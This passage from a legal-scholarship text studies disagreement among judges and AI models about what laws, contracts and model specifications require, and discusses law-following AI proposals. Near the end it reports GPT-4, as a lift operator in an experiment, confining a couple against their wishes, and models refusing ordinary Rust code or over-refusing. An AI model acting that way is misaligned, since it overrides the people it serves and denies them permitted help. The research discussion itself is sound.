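*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025) found a much larger disagreement between models than any in the split appeals. A seller might promise goods to one buyer and then receive a better offer from another. If the seller breaks the contract, the law normally requires it to pay *expectation damages*, enough money to put the first buyer in the position they would have been in if the seller had performed. When the new offer is high enough, the seller can pay those damages and still be better off than if it had kept the contract, which economists call an *efficient breach*.

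Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice on such problems from five AI systems. With no special instructions, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, Google's Gemini Pro did so 71.3 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. By Fischman's formula, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 would disagree in exactly 96.1 per cent of cases. All the models did the arithmetic correctly, calculating that breach became profitable at about $2,001.

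GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could also have agreed on what the law required and still given opposite recommendations. Contract law sets what the seller must pay after a breach, but it leaves the seller to decide whether to pay or perform. Oliver Wendell Holmes and Richard Posner thought the seller was free to do either, while the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberate breach wrongs the buyer in a way that money can't repair. GPT-5's advice fits the first view and Opus 4.1's the second.

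The models' advice also changed with details that shouldn't have affected the economics. When the contract included a *liquidated damages* clause, which sets the damages for a breach in advance, the models advised breach 8.9 percentage points more often on average. Rizner compares this with experiments in which people treated such a clause as permission to break the contract. Instructions to act as the client's attorney raised Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0, but had no effect on GPT-5, which already advised breach 100 per cent of the time. Rizner works for Filevine, which makes AI tools for lawyers. In the company's working paper, Rizner recommends that lawyers check important advice on several systems. The differences between the models seem too large for commercial interest to explain.

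### Guessing a hidden contract term

Those models disagreed on a matter that the contract and the law left to the client. Arbel and Hoffman argue that legal texts leave fewer such choices than lawyers think, at least in contracts. When a contract doesn't cover what has happened, a court may have to supply the missing term. Many scholars assume that the rest of the document offers little guidance, so the judge must rely on standard legal terms or personal views of good policy.

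To test this, Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts and hid one clause of each. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a dispute that the hidden clause would settle, and asked them to choose among four outcomes. In one dispute, an injured worker hires a law firm for 33.3 per cent of any compensation, rising to 40 per cent once the firm files a complaint in court. The next day the worker accepts $60,000 directly from the employer and tells the firm he no longer needs it. The hidden clause entitles the firm to its full share of a settlement made without its consent. A careful reader might guess this from other provisions, such as one that gives the firm a claim on any money the worker receives.

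The readers were 465 ordinary Americans recruited online, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Readers | What they read | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone guessing at random | nothing | 25% |
| Ordinary Americans | the contract without the clause | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | the contract without the clause | 59% |
| Language models | the contract without the clause | 88% |
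| Language models | only the title of the contract | 68% |
| Language models | a version rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The lawyers' small lead over ordinary readers is not statistically significant. The models' lead is significant, but it shrinks considerably once we allow for what they could guess without reading the contract. Knowing only the title raised their score 43 points above chance, and reading the text added 20 more, so about two thirds of their gain over chance came from general knowledge of how such deals work. Reading the text of the law firm's contract didn't help them. On a more unusual contract, between a rapper and his booking agency, their accuracy without the text fell almost to chance.

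The hardest contract for the models was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company that had forecast a large order and then refused to take the bottles. Lawyers did worse on it than ordinary readers, and the models did no better than ordinary readers. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong assumed that the company owed nothing without a signed purchase order. That is a sensible guess and probably the usual arrangement, but the parties had agreed otherwise. On a follow-up question about what price the manufacturer could charge, none of the 84 runs that had answered the main question correctly got the price right. Nearly all chose the contract price, which appeared conspicuously elsewhere in the document, though the hidden clause allowed the current market price.

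Arbel and Hoffman then repeated the test on 119 recent commercial contracts, most of them filed after two of the models had finished training. The models chose the right outcome 87 per cent of the time. Their score was 98 per cent for promissory notes, which follow a template, but 61 per cent for promises to cover the other side's losses, which parties negotiate. When the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial arrangement, the models were right 94 per cent of the time, and when it departed from that arrangement, 60 per cent. (A model did the sorting into usual and unusual, so these two figures are approximate.)

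The second figure matters more for determinacy because it comes closer to showing what the contract's own wording settled. It is well above the 25 per cent that guessing would produce, so the contracts did contain evidence of unusual terms. But a judge who relied on a model would be wrong on two in five unusual contracts. Arbel and Hoffman say that the models still beat every group of people on such contracts. The comparison is weak because the people never saw the 119 contracts, and the lawyers' 59 per cent comes from the three original ones.

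Another of Arbel and Hoffman's tests gives more reason for caution. They asked three models yes-or-no questions about disputes under 145 contracts, and selected the questions that models tended to get wrong without seeing the contract. On these questions, reading the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent. They take this as evidence that the text mattered. It did correct a misleading first impression, but accuracy was still no better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

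Agreement among models is weaker confirmation of an answer than it seems, because models that learned from similar material may make the same mistakes. All six models gave wrong answers on the same five of the 119 contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. In each of the five, the parties had reversed a usual arrangement, for example by letting a licensee transfer its rights to anyone without asking the licensor.

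### What counts as the right answer

James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that no experiment can establish whether a model interprets legal texts correctly, because nobody has the true legal meaning to check its answers against. Arbel and Hoffman designed their experiment partly to meet this objection. The hidden clause was in the contract the parties signed, so the researchers know what the parties agreed to.

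This reply is good as far as it goes, but a hidden clause still needs interpreting. In the bottles case, the clause let the manufacturer bill for stock that it held "as a result of a purchase order or forecast" and that had become obsolete or been stored for more than three months. One of the four answers was that the tea company must pay because of its forecast, and another was that it must pay because the bottles had been stored so long. Arbel and Hoffman count only the first as correct, though they concede that the second is tempting. Someone who had read the whole clause could reasonably pick either.

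Real gaps may also differ from manufactured ones. Parties sometimes leave out a point because they know they disagree about it and would rather sign than argue. Arbel and Hoffman accept that in such cases there is no agreement to recover. They note that the gaps that reach a judge may be harder to fill than those in their experiment because of which disputes go to court. In contracts that never lead to a dispute, the text and ordinary commercial practice may settle even more than their 88 per cent suggests.

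The objection is stronger against the other tests, which had no hidden clause to reveal. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treated the real court's majority as correct, although one of the three judges dissented in each case and a different panel might have ruled the other way. Using lawyers instead wouldn't solve the problem. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that each lawyer may answer differently, so someone would still have to decide which answers were legally sound. Purushothama and colleagues compared their models with a survey but did not treat the majority as correct, because they were studying how people understand a phrase, not who should win the case.

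Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, go further and argue that no survey or model could supply an objective meaning, because applying a legal term to facts always involves a judgment about what ought to happen. That seems right for a test such as whether a restriction on speech is more extensive than necessary, but it seems unlikely to hold for every legal term. Whether paint is water under a home insurance policy seems to be a question about what a word means, and most people in the survey had no trouble answering it.

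## Whether disagreement shows gaps in the law or mistakes by judges

Studies of judges, like studies of language models, have no answer key, so votes alone can't show whether a disagreement comes from a gap in the law or from a mistake. Fischman works out which combinations of gaps and mistakes are consistent with a court's decisions, without choosing between the two explanations.

### How gaps and mistakes trade off

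Fischman gives the example of a court of seven judges who would grant 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent of the same claims. If his formula for two judges is extended to the whole court, two of the seven picked at random would disagree in at least 21 per cent of cases and at most about 50 per cent. The minimum holds if all seven rank the claims from strongest to weakest in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. The maximum holds if the grants are spread so evenly that every claimant would win before two or three of the seven judges.

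Suppose first that every claim has one correct result, and that the law requires a grant in 30 per cent of them. The judge who grants 10 per cent must be wrongly refusing at least 20 per cent of all claims, and the judge who grants 60 per cent must be wrongly granting at least 30 per cent. If the judges share the work equally, the error rate for the whole court is at least

(20 + 10 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 20 + 30) / 7 = 12.9 per cent.

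If every case has one correct answer, these judges are wrong at least 12.9 per cent of the time. The error rate is lowest if the correct share is 30 per cent, because that is the median of the seven rates.

Now suppose the law requires a judge to grant a share *r* of claims and permits either result in a further share *d*. A judge who never errs will grant between *r* and *r* + *d*. If a judge's grant rate falls outside that range, the judge's error rate must be at least the distance from the grant rate to the nearer end of the range. If *d* is 20 per cent, for example, the minimum average error is lowest when *r* is between 20 and 25 per cent. With *r* at 20 per cent, the four judges who grant between 20 and 40 per cent of claims may have made no mistakes, but the other three must have erred in at least 10, 10 and 20 per cent of their cases, which averages 5.7 per cent over all seven judges.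 The same calculation for other values of *d* gives these results.

| Share of cases the law leaves open | Least possible error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Fischman calls the line through such points the *indeterminacy-error curve*. Only combinations on or above the line are possible. If no judge errs, the law must leave at least half the cases open, because the range has to stretch from the strictest judge at 10 per cent to the most generous at 60. This minimum depends only on those two judges, whereas the 12.9 per cent figure depends on all seven.

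Every figure in the table is a minimum. If every case has one right answer, and that answer was usually the opposite of what most of the seven judges thought, they could also be wrong 87.1 per cent of the time. Fischman considers this implausible for most courts, though it could happen where the law is out of date or the legal system unjust.

### Asylum claims in New York

Fischman applied the method to 2,593 decisions that the New York immigration court made in 2003 on claims by Chinese applicants who had sought asylum on their own initiative and not as a defence to deportation. He chose this narrow group so that the judges' caseloads would be comparable. Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 of these cases, one granted 89 per cent and another 2 per cent, and the rest were spread fairly evenly in between. TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* shows a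 similar spread in a larger set of 24,164 Chinese cases in New York, where 34 judges had refusal rates from 7.3 to 92.8 per cent.

Two of Fischman's judges picked at random would disagree in 27 to 52 per cent of cases, after allowing for chance variation in their rates. If every claim had one correct result, at least 20 per cent of the decisions were wrong, and if the law left 20 per cent of the claims open, at least 10 per cent were wrong. All the decisions could have been correct only if the law left at least 84 per cent of the claims open.

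A quick check supports the first of these figures. If the judges' rates were spread evenly from 2 to 89 per cent, their average distance from the middle would be a quarter of 87 points, or about 22. On the same assumption, if the law left half of the claims open, about 4 per cent of decisions would still be errors. The 84 per cent is slightly below the 87-point gap between the two extreme judges, presumably because it allows for chance. These figures come from a draft in which Fischman warned that he had applied one of his statistical techniques incorrectly, though he suspected that correcting it would change little.

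He counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as refusals, because applicants assigned a strict judge were more likely to give up, and leaving those claims out would have biased the comparison. This is sensible for measuring how much the choice of judge matters, but "error" is an odd word for refusals that nobody ruled on.

Many of the other mistakes, if they were mistakes, would have been about facts. An applicant must show a "well-founded fear of persecution", and *persecution* is a vague word, but the judge must also decide whether to believe the applicant. David Martin, quoted in *Beyond Grant or Deny*, says the judge has to work out what happened in a distant country from general human rights reports and the applicant's testimony. Two judges who agree about what the statute means can still reach opposite results because one thinks the applicant is lying. Fischman's figures for error and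 indeterminacy cover both legal and factual questions, so the 84 per cent can't be read as the share of claims in which the words of the statute were unclear.

How a government should respond to the disparities depends partly on whether they come from gaps in the law or mistakes by judges. Refugee Roulette recommended better screening and training of immigration judges and closer review by appeal courts, which would probably reduce mistakes. But Fischman notes that if the law permits either result, it is less obvious why an appeal court should choose instead of the immigration judge. The legal scholar Stephen Legomsky expected only marginal improvements from such reforms, partly because he thought the law left the outcome of many asylum claims open.

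### What each theory of law assumes

We can't tell from the votes alone where a court lies on the curve, so we need an assumption about law. If *d* is zero, as Dworkin assumes, the New York court's error rate is at least 20 per cent. That is high but not absurd, given that about 23 per cent of the federal judges in the car accident experiment departed from a plain rule.

Votes can neither refute nor support that assumption, so the case for right answers has to come from legal argument. In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) considers the usual explanations of why a judge might have to look outside the law for an answer, including vague words, balancing tests, silence and contradictory provisions. He tentatively concludes that none of them succeeds, though he acknowledges that most legal scholars think otherwise. The US Supreme Court divided on a similar question in *Loper Bright* (2024),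 which overruled *Chevron*. The majority said that statutes have "a single, best meaning", while the dissenters thought that some questions about them have no single right answer.

Even if every legal question has a right answer, people may be unable to identify it. Philosophers distinguish *metaphysical* indeterminacy, where no correct answer exists, from *epistemic* indeterminacy, where one may exist but can't be known. Fischman's method works with either kind, and a person who has to obey a statute is in much the same position in both cases.

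For Hart, *d* is above zero but fairly small, because judges have a choice only in the doubtful cases at the edge of a rule, which he called its *penumbra*. If asylum is an ordinary field of law, the New York figures are hard to explain on his view, because the 27 judges would all have agreed in at most 16 per cent of cases. He could reply that unanimity among 27 judges is a very strict test, and that a judge who refuses 98 per cent of claims is getting plain cases wrong.

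Hart's account becomes circular if "plain" means only that judges agree, because no data could then count against the claim that judges agree in plain cases. The claim can be tested only if someone identifies the plain cases before seeing the decisions. Kalven and Zeisel's survey came close to this by having judges rate the evidence as clear or close, but the same judge supplied both the rating and one of the two verdicts being compared, and the rating concerned the evidence rather than the law.

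The third approach assumes that if nearly all judges would decide a case the same way, their answer must be correct. Fischman cites several scholars who make this assumption. The philosopher Brian Bix justifies it by arguing that if law is a matter of social fact, a consensus among judges about how to decide cases may be what makes a rule law, in which case they can't all be wrong about it. The assumption rules out the extreme possibility that most decisions are mistaken. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez 2025) similarly tests courts' claims about a text's plain meaning against the consensus of ordinary and expert readers.

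Whether a disagreement shows a gap in the law or a mistake can depend on how much agreement counts as a consensus. The preparers in *Money*'s 1988 tax test split 38 to 12 over how to deduct the magazine subscription. If 75 per cent agreement settles the law, the 12 made a mistake, but if it takes 80 per cent, the question was open and nobody did. We can't determine from the data which threshold is right.

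A worse problem is that people can agree on a mistake. In the same test, twenty preparers overlooked a recent change in the law. If 45 had overlooked it, a headcount would have shown near-unanimity for a rule that Congress had abolished. Defenders of the consensus view can answer that only competent judges count, and that competent judges know about recent statutes. But that argument is circular unless they can test competence without relying on whether judges get the law right.

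### Asking people whether the law is clear

A more direct approach is to ask judges whether the law left them a choice. *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2010) suggests that their answers are unreliable. In a survey of nearly a thousand law students, those who strongly preferred one side to win were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous. When students were asked instead whether ordinary readers would find it ambiguous, their answers no longer followed their preferences. If judges are like these students, two judges with strong but opposite feelings about a case will both sincerely report that the law left them no choice.

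Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, extended the work from ambiguity to meaning. They gave more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, disputes from real Supreme Court cases. One concerned a drug dealer who offered to swap his gun for cocaine, and asked whether he had "used" a firearm in a drug offence. Students first said who should win as a matter of policy, setting the statute aside. Then they set their preference aside and chose the better reading. (The researchers varied the order of the questions and found that it made no difference.)

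The clearest results came from a statute that punishes anyone who "knowingly" ships pornography involving a minor. The question was whether the seller must know that the performer is a minor. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85 per cent thought the government's reading fitted the ordinary meaning better, compared with 11 per cent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. Students' preferences still affected their answers when the researchers asked what the drafters had intended. But when the researchers asked which reading ordinary readers would choose, 37 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second picked the government's.

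These percentages give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement came from preference. Two students, one from each of the opposed groups, would have disagreed 77 per cent of the time when giving their own view of the ordinary meaning, and 47 per cent of the time when judging what ordinary readers would think. Separating judgment from preference therefore removed a good deal of disagreement, but the remaining rate was close to the 50 per cent that chance would produce. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from uncertainty about what other people think rather than from real ambiguity in the statute.

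The ordinary-readers question worked less well in the disputes about false statements and experts' fees, where it weakened the link with preference but did not eliminate it. The correlation also doesn't prove that preference caused the reading, because a student who finds a text clear may come to prefer the side it favours. Students also tended to predict that courts would rule as they wished. If litigants do the same, some cases reach court because both sides expect to win, even though the law is clear.

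### Whether trained judges converge

*‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?* tested whether experienced judges have the same difficulty. One of its two problems concerned a law against "depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 large reusable water containers in the desert by the Mexican border, meaning to come back and refill them. The study varied who the defendants were, which has no bearing on whether the containers were junk. Half of the participants read that they were aid workers leaving water for people crossing illegally, and the other half that they were construction workers building a border fence, who would drink the water themselves.

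The researchers measured participants' outlooks with four statements about government, equality and wealth. The public's answers followed their outlooks, but the judges' did not. The 217 practising lawyers resembled the judges, while the 284 law students divided along the same lines as the public, though somewhat less sharply. This suggests that the results from Farnsworth and colleagues, whose participants had barely started law school, may not carry over to judges.

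*Situation sense* is Llewellyn's phrase for the ability lawyers acquire through training and practice to recognize what kind of case they have. Llewellyn is famous for showing that legal rules can support either side, but he also thought that the results of disputes about law were predictable "to a truly amazing degree". In his account, this shared ability produces agreement that the rules alone would not.

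The experiment is hard to use as evidence about gaps, because the researchers chose ambiguous statutes and judges of very different outlooks still largely agreed about them. Hart might say that the statutes were clearer than they looked to a layman. A sceptic might say that the text left the answer open and the profession had taught its members to resolve it in the same way. Under the consensus view, the law had an answer in either case, because an answer that the whole profession shares is the law.

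The experiment is better evidence about one source of error. If the statute has one answer, a judge who would fine the construction workers but let off the aid workers must have got one of the two cases wrong. If the statute is open, neither result is an error, but the judge has still chosen between them on a ground that the law excludes. The judges as a group showed little sign of either, but they were volunteers from state courts, mostly attending judicial conferences. The outlook scales also measure general attitudes, so they could miss the sort of sympathy that a particular defendant aroused in the war-crimes appeal.

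### Evidence that could narrow the range

Records that courts already have can sometimes narrow the bounds. Fischman suggests dividing cases by type, such as the applicant's country or the legal claim, and calculating the bounds for each group separately. This never widens the overall range, though it sometimes leaves it unchanged. If two asylum judges each grant half of their cases, their overall rates are compatible with perfect agreement. But if one grants 80 per cent of religious claims and 20 per cent of political ones, the other does the reverse, and the two kinds are equally common, they must disagree at least 60 per cent of the time. If every claim has one correct answer, the two judges must also be wrong in at least 30 per cent of their decisions on average.

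Researchers could also have the same judge decide the same file twice, perhaps a year apart and with the names changed. Two judges who hold identical views, but who each depart from them at random in 10 per cent of cases through tiredness or misreading, will disagree with each other 18 per cent of the time and contradict their own earlier decisions just as often. So if judges contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict their colleagues, differences of legal opinion explain little of the disagreement. Researchers could then show each judge both decisions. A judge who disowns one has found a mistake, while one who defends both as lawful is saying that the law allowed either. Farnsworth and colleagues' results are a reason not to take such reports at face value.

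Written reasons can reveal votes that any theory of law, whether Hart's, Dworkin's or the sceptics', can treat as mistakes rather than signs of a gap. In the war-crimes experiment, they showed that one judge had voted for the wrong side by accident and another had upheld a conviction despite the prosecution's concession. But Fischman points out that a wrong result always has a faulty justification, whereas a judge can reach the right result by bad reasoning, so errors of reasoning are at least as common as errors of result. Judges may also write down the reasons that sound best instead of the ones that led to their decision.

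Disagreement that continues after judges have heard each other out may be the most useful evidence on this question. The lexicographer and legal writer Bryan Garner observes in *Ambiguity in Law* that disagreement alone doesn't establish ambiguity, since judges can be mistaken. Continued disagreement among careful readers is better evidence. In sentencing councils, judges already commit themselves to a recommendation before they discuss the case. If judges followed the same procedure on a question of statutory meaning, researchers could see how many disagreements came from mistakes, such as missing a subsection, and ended when another judge pointed them out.

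The second vote would have to be private, because judges sometimes give way to avoid the trouble of a dissent. Some of the remaining disagreements would be between judges who accept the same sources of law but read them differently, and these would probably be the best evidence of a gap that anyone could get. Others would be between judges who differ over what counts as a source, such as whether a committee report can show what a statute means. Hart and Dworkin also disagreed about whether the law has an answer to the question of what counts as a source.

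## What the measurements imply for an AI told to follow legal texts

Several groups of researchers now want AI systems to obey the law, or to apply their developers' rules as a court would apply a statute. How well this would work depends partly on how often the texts determine what the system should do. A system that must obey a disputed statute has to act on some reading of it, whether the statute has one right answer or several.

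### Proposals for law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should require AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to refuse illegal actions even when users order them. The duty would cover a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and would matter most in high-stakes settings such as government. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can already reason about ordinary legal text, and future agents could consult lawyers in hard cases.

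The proposal allows for hard cases that the law doesn't settle, but it assumes that they are few enough to refer to a lawyer and that the agent can recognise them. How many there are depends partly on which laws the agent must follow. An early online post, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, limited the idea to "some defined set of human-originating rules". A set built around theft and fraud would leave fewer questions open than one that included the test for asylum.

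O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, defend law as a guide by comparing it with morality. They argue that law comes from a small set of authoritative sources, that its prohibitions tend to be clearer, and that courts can resolve disputes about what it means. Their argument requires only that law be more determinate than morality, which is plausible. But a court's power to resolve a question doesn't help an agent until the court uses it, and the Supreme Court resolved only a third of the circuit splits that Beim and Rader followed.

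Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe a wider research programme to make AI systems obey laws, use methods of legal interpretation when a developer's rules are unclear, and borrow legal structures such as an employee's duties to an employer. They accept that law is often indeterminate, but reply that every set of rules in ordinary language has the same problem. Legal systems at least have partial remedies, such as precedent and the *canons of construction*, traditional rules of thumb for reading statutes. This reply assumes that such methods narrow the range of readings, but Llewellyn's remark about contradictory premises is a reason to doubt that.

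Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe behaviour. If the law permits more than one result, an agent meets that bound by reaching any of them. But when people merely disagree about what the law requires, one developer may hold its agent to a stricter reading than another does.

### From courts to AI agents

The disagreement rates measured among judges overstate how often an AI agent doing routine work would meet unclear law. Most of these rates come from disputes that reached a court or from files that researchers picked because they were difficult. An agent that pays invoices, books travel and answers customers would mostly do things that nobody would challenge.

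But agreement among people may also overstate how much the text determines. Judges have similar training, read the same precedents, discuss cases with colleagues and know that a higher court may reverse them. The words of the statute alone can't explain why judges agreed about the water containers in the wildlife preserve when the public did not. An agent that has learned from judicial opinions and can look up precedents would share some of this background, but it would have no colleagues to discuss cases with unless someone built that in, and no appeals court would review most of its actions.

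People also rely on officials not to enforce every rule to the letter. According to the workshop proceedings, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. A speed limit is about as determinate as a rule can be, but drivers and police treat it as approximate. An agent that followed the text exactly would apply a stricter law than the one people live under, even though nobody disagrees about what the text means.

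Finally, agents will meet situations that no court has considered. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. The city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of this asked to go to the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety, then later released them, reasoning that longer confinement would do more harm than good. The rule did not change, but the model had to decide what counted as harm.

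Some legal rules will be untested when an AI is the one acting. Many crimes require intent, and Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts like this may not suit AI systems. At the workshop, participants split evenly over whether a person's mental state is a real inner fact or whatever best explains their behaviour. For AI systems, most favoured some version of the second view, though many doubted that AI systems have mental states at all. Until courts take a position, it will be unclear when an AI agent that sends a customer a false statement has done what the law of fraud forbids.

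### How differently models read rules written for AI

Developers already train models on written rules, and researchers have measured how much models differ in reading them. He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and reworded each as a requirement on a single response. Five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On two of those rules, which concern equal treatment and a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

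A panel of five models counts as divided even if only one dissents. If each model answers yes or no, two models picked at random differ 40 per cent of the time when the split is four to one and 60 per cent when it is three to two. So if a rule divides the panel in half of the conversations, two models picked at random disagree in 20 to 30 per cent of all conversations. If it divides the panel in 85 per cent, they disagree in 34 to 51 per cent.

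Part of this probably comes from asking whether a rule was obeyed in conversations it had little to do with. He and colleagues also had a program rewrite five of the rules to reduce disagreement, this time between twelve ways of reading a rule that they prescribed to a single model. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version said that a response must not "promote or condone" them. A recipe for apple pie plainly doesn't promote torture, but it is hard to say whether it discourages it. On a scale from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split, average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. (The paper's commentary on this rule seems to have the two versions the wrong way round.)

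Most of the seven people who compared the chosen rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. But a neutral history of slavery satisfies the new rule and arguably not the old one, so some of the extra agreement may arise because the new rule requires less. He et al. acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended. A developer can rewrite its own rules this way, but an agent can't rewrite a statute it has to obey.

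Telling the five models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly or according to their purpose, also helped reduce disagreement. The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on the five most divisive rules when they had no such instruction. But the best instruction varied from rule to rule, and few instructions worked for the rule about humanity's benefit.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Three models each read the whole document and graded 5,000 responses from OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The table counts both non-compliant and ambiguous grades as objections.

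| Grader | Responses it objected to | Agreement with Claude 4 Sonnet | Agreement with o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% | | 67.5% |
| o3 | 35.5% | 67.5% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 72.4% | 76.8% |

On average, two graders disagreed on 28 per cent of the responses. Kappa was 0.42, almost the same as for judges and juries in Kalven and Zeisel's trials. Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. Given how often o3 and Gemini each objected, Fischman's formula puts the minimum disagreement between them at 1 per cent of responses, but they disagreed on 23 per cent.

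Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the document rather than oversights. In one case, a response gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they had requested, without evolution or climate change. The grader o3 found nothing false in it and passed it. Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. Lawyers also argue about questions like whether an omission can be inaccurate.

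These rates can't be applied to ordinary conversations, because Zhang and colleagues generated their scenarios to force a choice between two values. The rates for litigated cases are similarly unrepresentative of ordinary situations. The graders are models from 2025, and newer ones may agree more.

### Steady answers and copied readings

A developer could remove visible disagreement by using one model for everything, but that would not make the text clearer. Repeated answers from one model still come from a single decider. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each gave nearly uniform advice about breaking a profitable contract, but in opposite directions.

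Agreement between different models is better evidence, but it can be fragile too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) put the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and university admissions, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The two models' answers were very consistent with each other, but they changed with the wording of the prompt, and both models reversed themselves in every case when given standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could make. Their original agreement was therefore weak evidence that the text had settled the questions. The reversals don't show that the Constitution leaves the questions open, since models tend to give way to whoever is arguing with them.

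Applying a single reading to every case also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 60 per cent of competent judges prefer reading A of a benefits rule and 40 per cent prefer reading B. If a thousand such judges decide a thousand claims each, they apply A to about 600,000 claims and B to about 400,000. A model that prefers A applies it to all one million. If A is correct, the judges make about 400,000 mistakes and the model makes none. If B is correct, the judges make about 600,000 and the model makes a million.

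The model would at least treat like cases alike, and once a court corrected it, the developer could change every copy. But a court has to learn of the problem first. The Supreme Court often takes a case because circuits conflict, and a model that decides every case the same way would create no such conflict. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", by which a choice removed from one part of the interpretive process reappears in another. Here the choice between A and B would pass from a thousand judges to whoever picked the model and wrote its instructions, and they might not realise they were making it.

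### An agent that takes 10,000 regulated actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that some law governs. A share *c* of them falls in a contested zone, where competent deciders could reasonably differ about what the law requires, and two deciders disagree there at a rate *d*. Outside the zone the law is clear, and they disagree only when one of them slips, at a rate *e*. The expected number of actions on which the two would differ is

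10,000 × [*c* × *d* + (1 − *c*) × *e*].

The 28 per cent from the Model Spec test is a reasonable starting value for *d*. A low alternative is Taboni's 20 per cent, the rate at which a second appeals court contradicts the first on a new question, and a high one is the 51 per cent from the federal judges who read the Horvat file. Nobody has measured *c* or *e* for an AI agent, so their starting values of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent are guesses.

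| Assumption changed | Disagreements in the contested zone | Disagreements elsewhere | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (*c* = 1%, *d* = 28%, *e* = 0.1%) | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| *c* = 0.1% | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| *c* = 5% | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| *d* = 20% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| *d* = 51% | 51 | 10 | 61 |
| *e* = 1% | 28 | 99 | 127 |

The total is most sensitive to the two quantities that nobody has measured. It ranges only from 30 to 61 across the measured values of *d*, but from 13 to 150 across plausible values of *c*. If the agent and its checker get even 1 per cent of clear questions wrong, these mistakes outnumber genuine disputes by more than three to one. An error rate of 1 per cent is not pessimistic for long tasks, since GPT-6 without web search got about 17 per cent of the cells in tax returns wrong.

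The most misleading calculation would apply the 28 per cent to every action, which gives 2,800 disagreements, more than seventy times the starting estimate.

The number of the 28 disagreements that involve unlawful acts depends on the theory of law. If every contested question has one right answer, Spencer's formula for judges and juries, with the same assumptions, implies that each decider is right about 83 per cent of the time, so the agent breaks the law in about 17 of its 100 contested actions. If the law leaves all 100 open, the agent breaks the law in none of them.

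### What an agent could do in a contested case

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the AI ask a person in hard cases. The workshop proceedings add that consulting lawyers on every legal question would make an agent far less efficient, so the agent would have to identify the contested ones. Suppose it recognises 90 of the 100 contested actions in the example and mistakenly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900. It would send a lawyer 288 questions, fewer than a third of them contested, and settle 10 contested ones by itself. The agent couldn't reliably find contested questions by asking itself the same question repeatedly, because in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test the questions on which a model's answers were unstable mostly differed from one model to the next. Disagreement between several models is probably a better signal.

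A lawyer who answers also gives only one reading, and another lawyer might give a different one, but a person is then responsible for the choice. Kolt and colleagues point out that agency law sometimes obliges an agent to seek clarification from its principal, the person it acts for. Clarification works well for an ambiguous instruction, because the principal knows what he or she meant, but it can't settle what a statute means.

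The AI could instead refuse whenever a plausible interpretation forbids the action. The Model Spec test suggests that this would rule out a large share of responses. Each of the three graders objected to between 36 and 48 per cent of the test's responses, but the table's figures imply that between 58 and 66 per cent drew an objection from at least one grader. Developers already struggle with models that refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues found models that refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust, apparently because the code used a standard feature called "unsafe".

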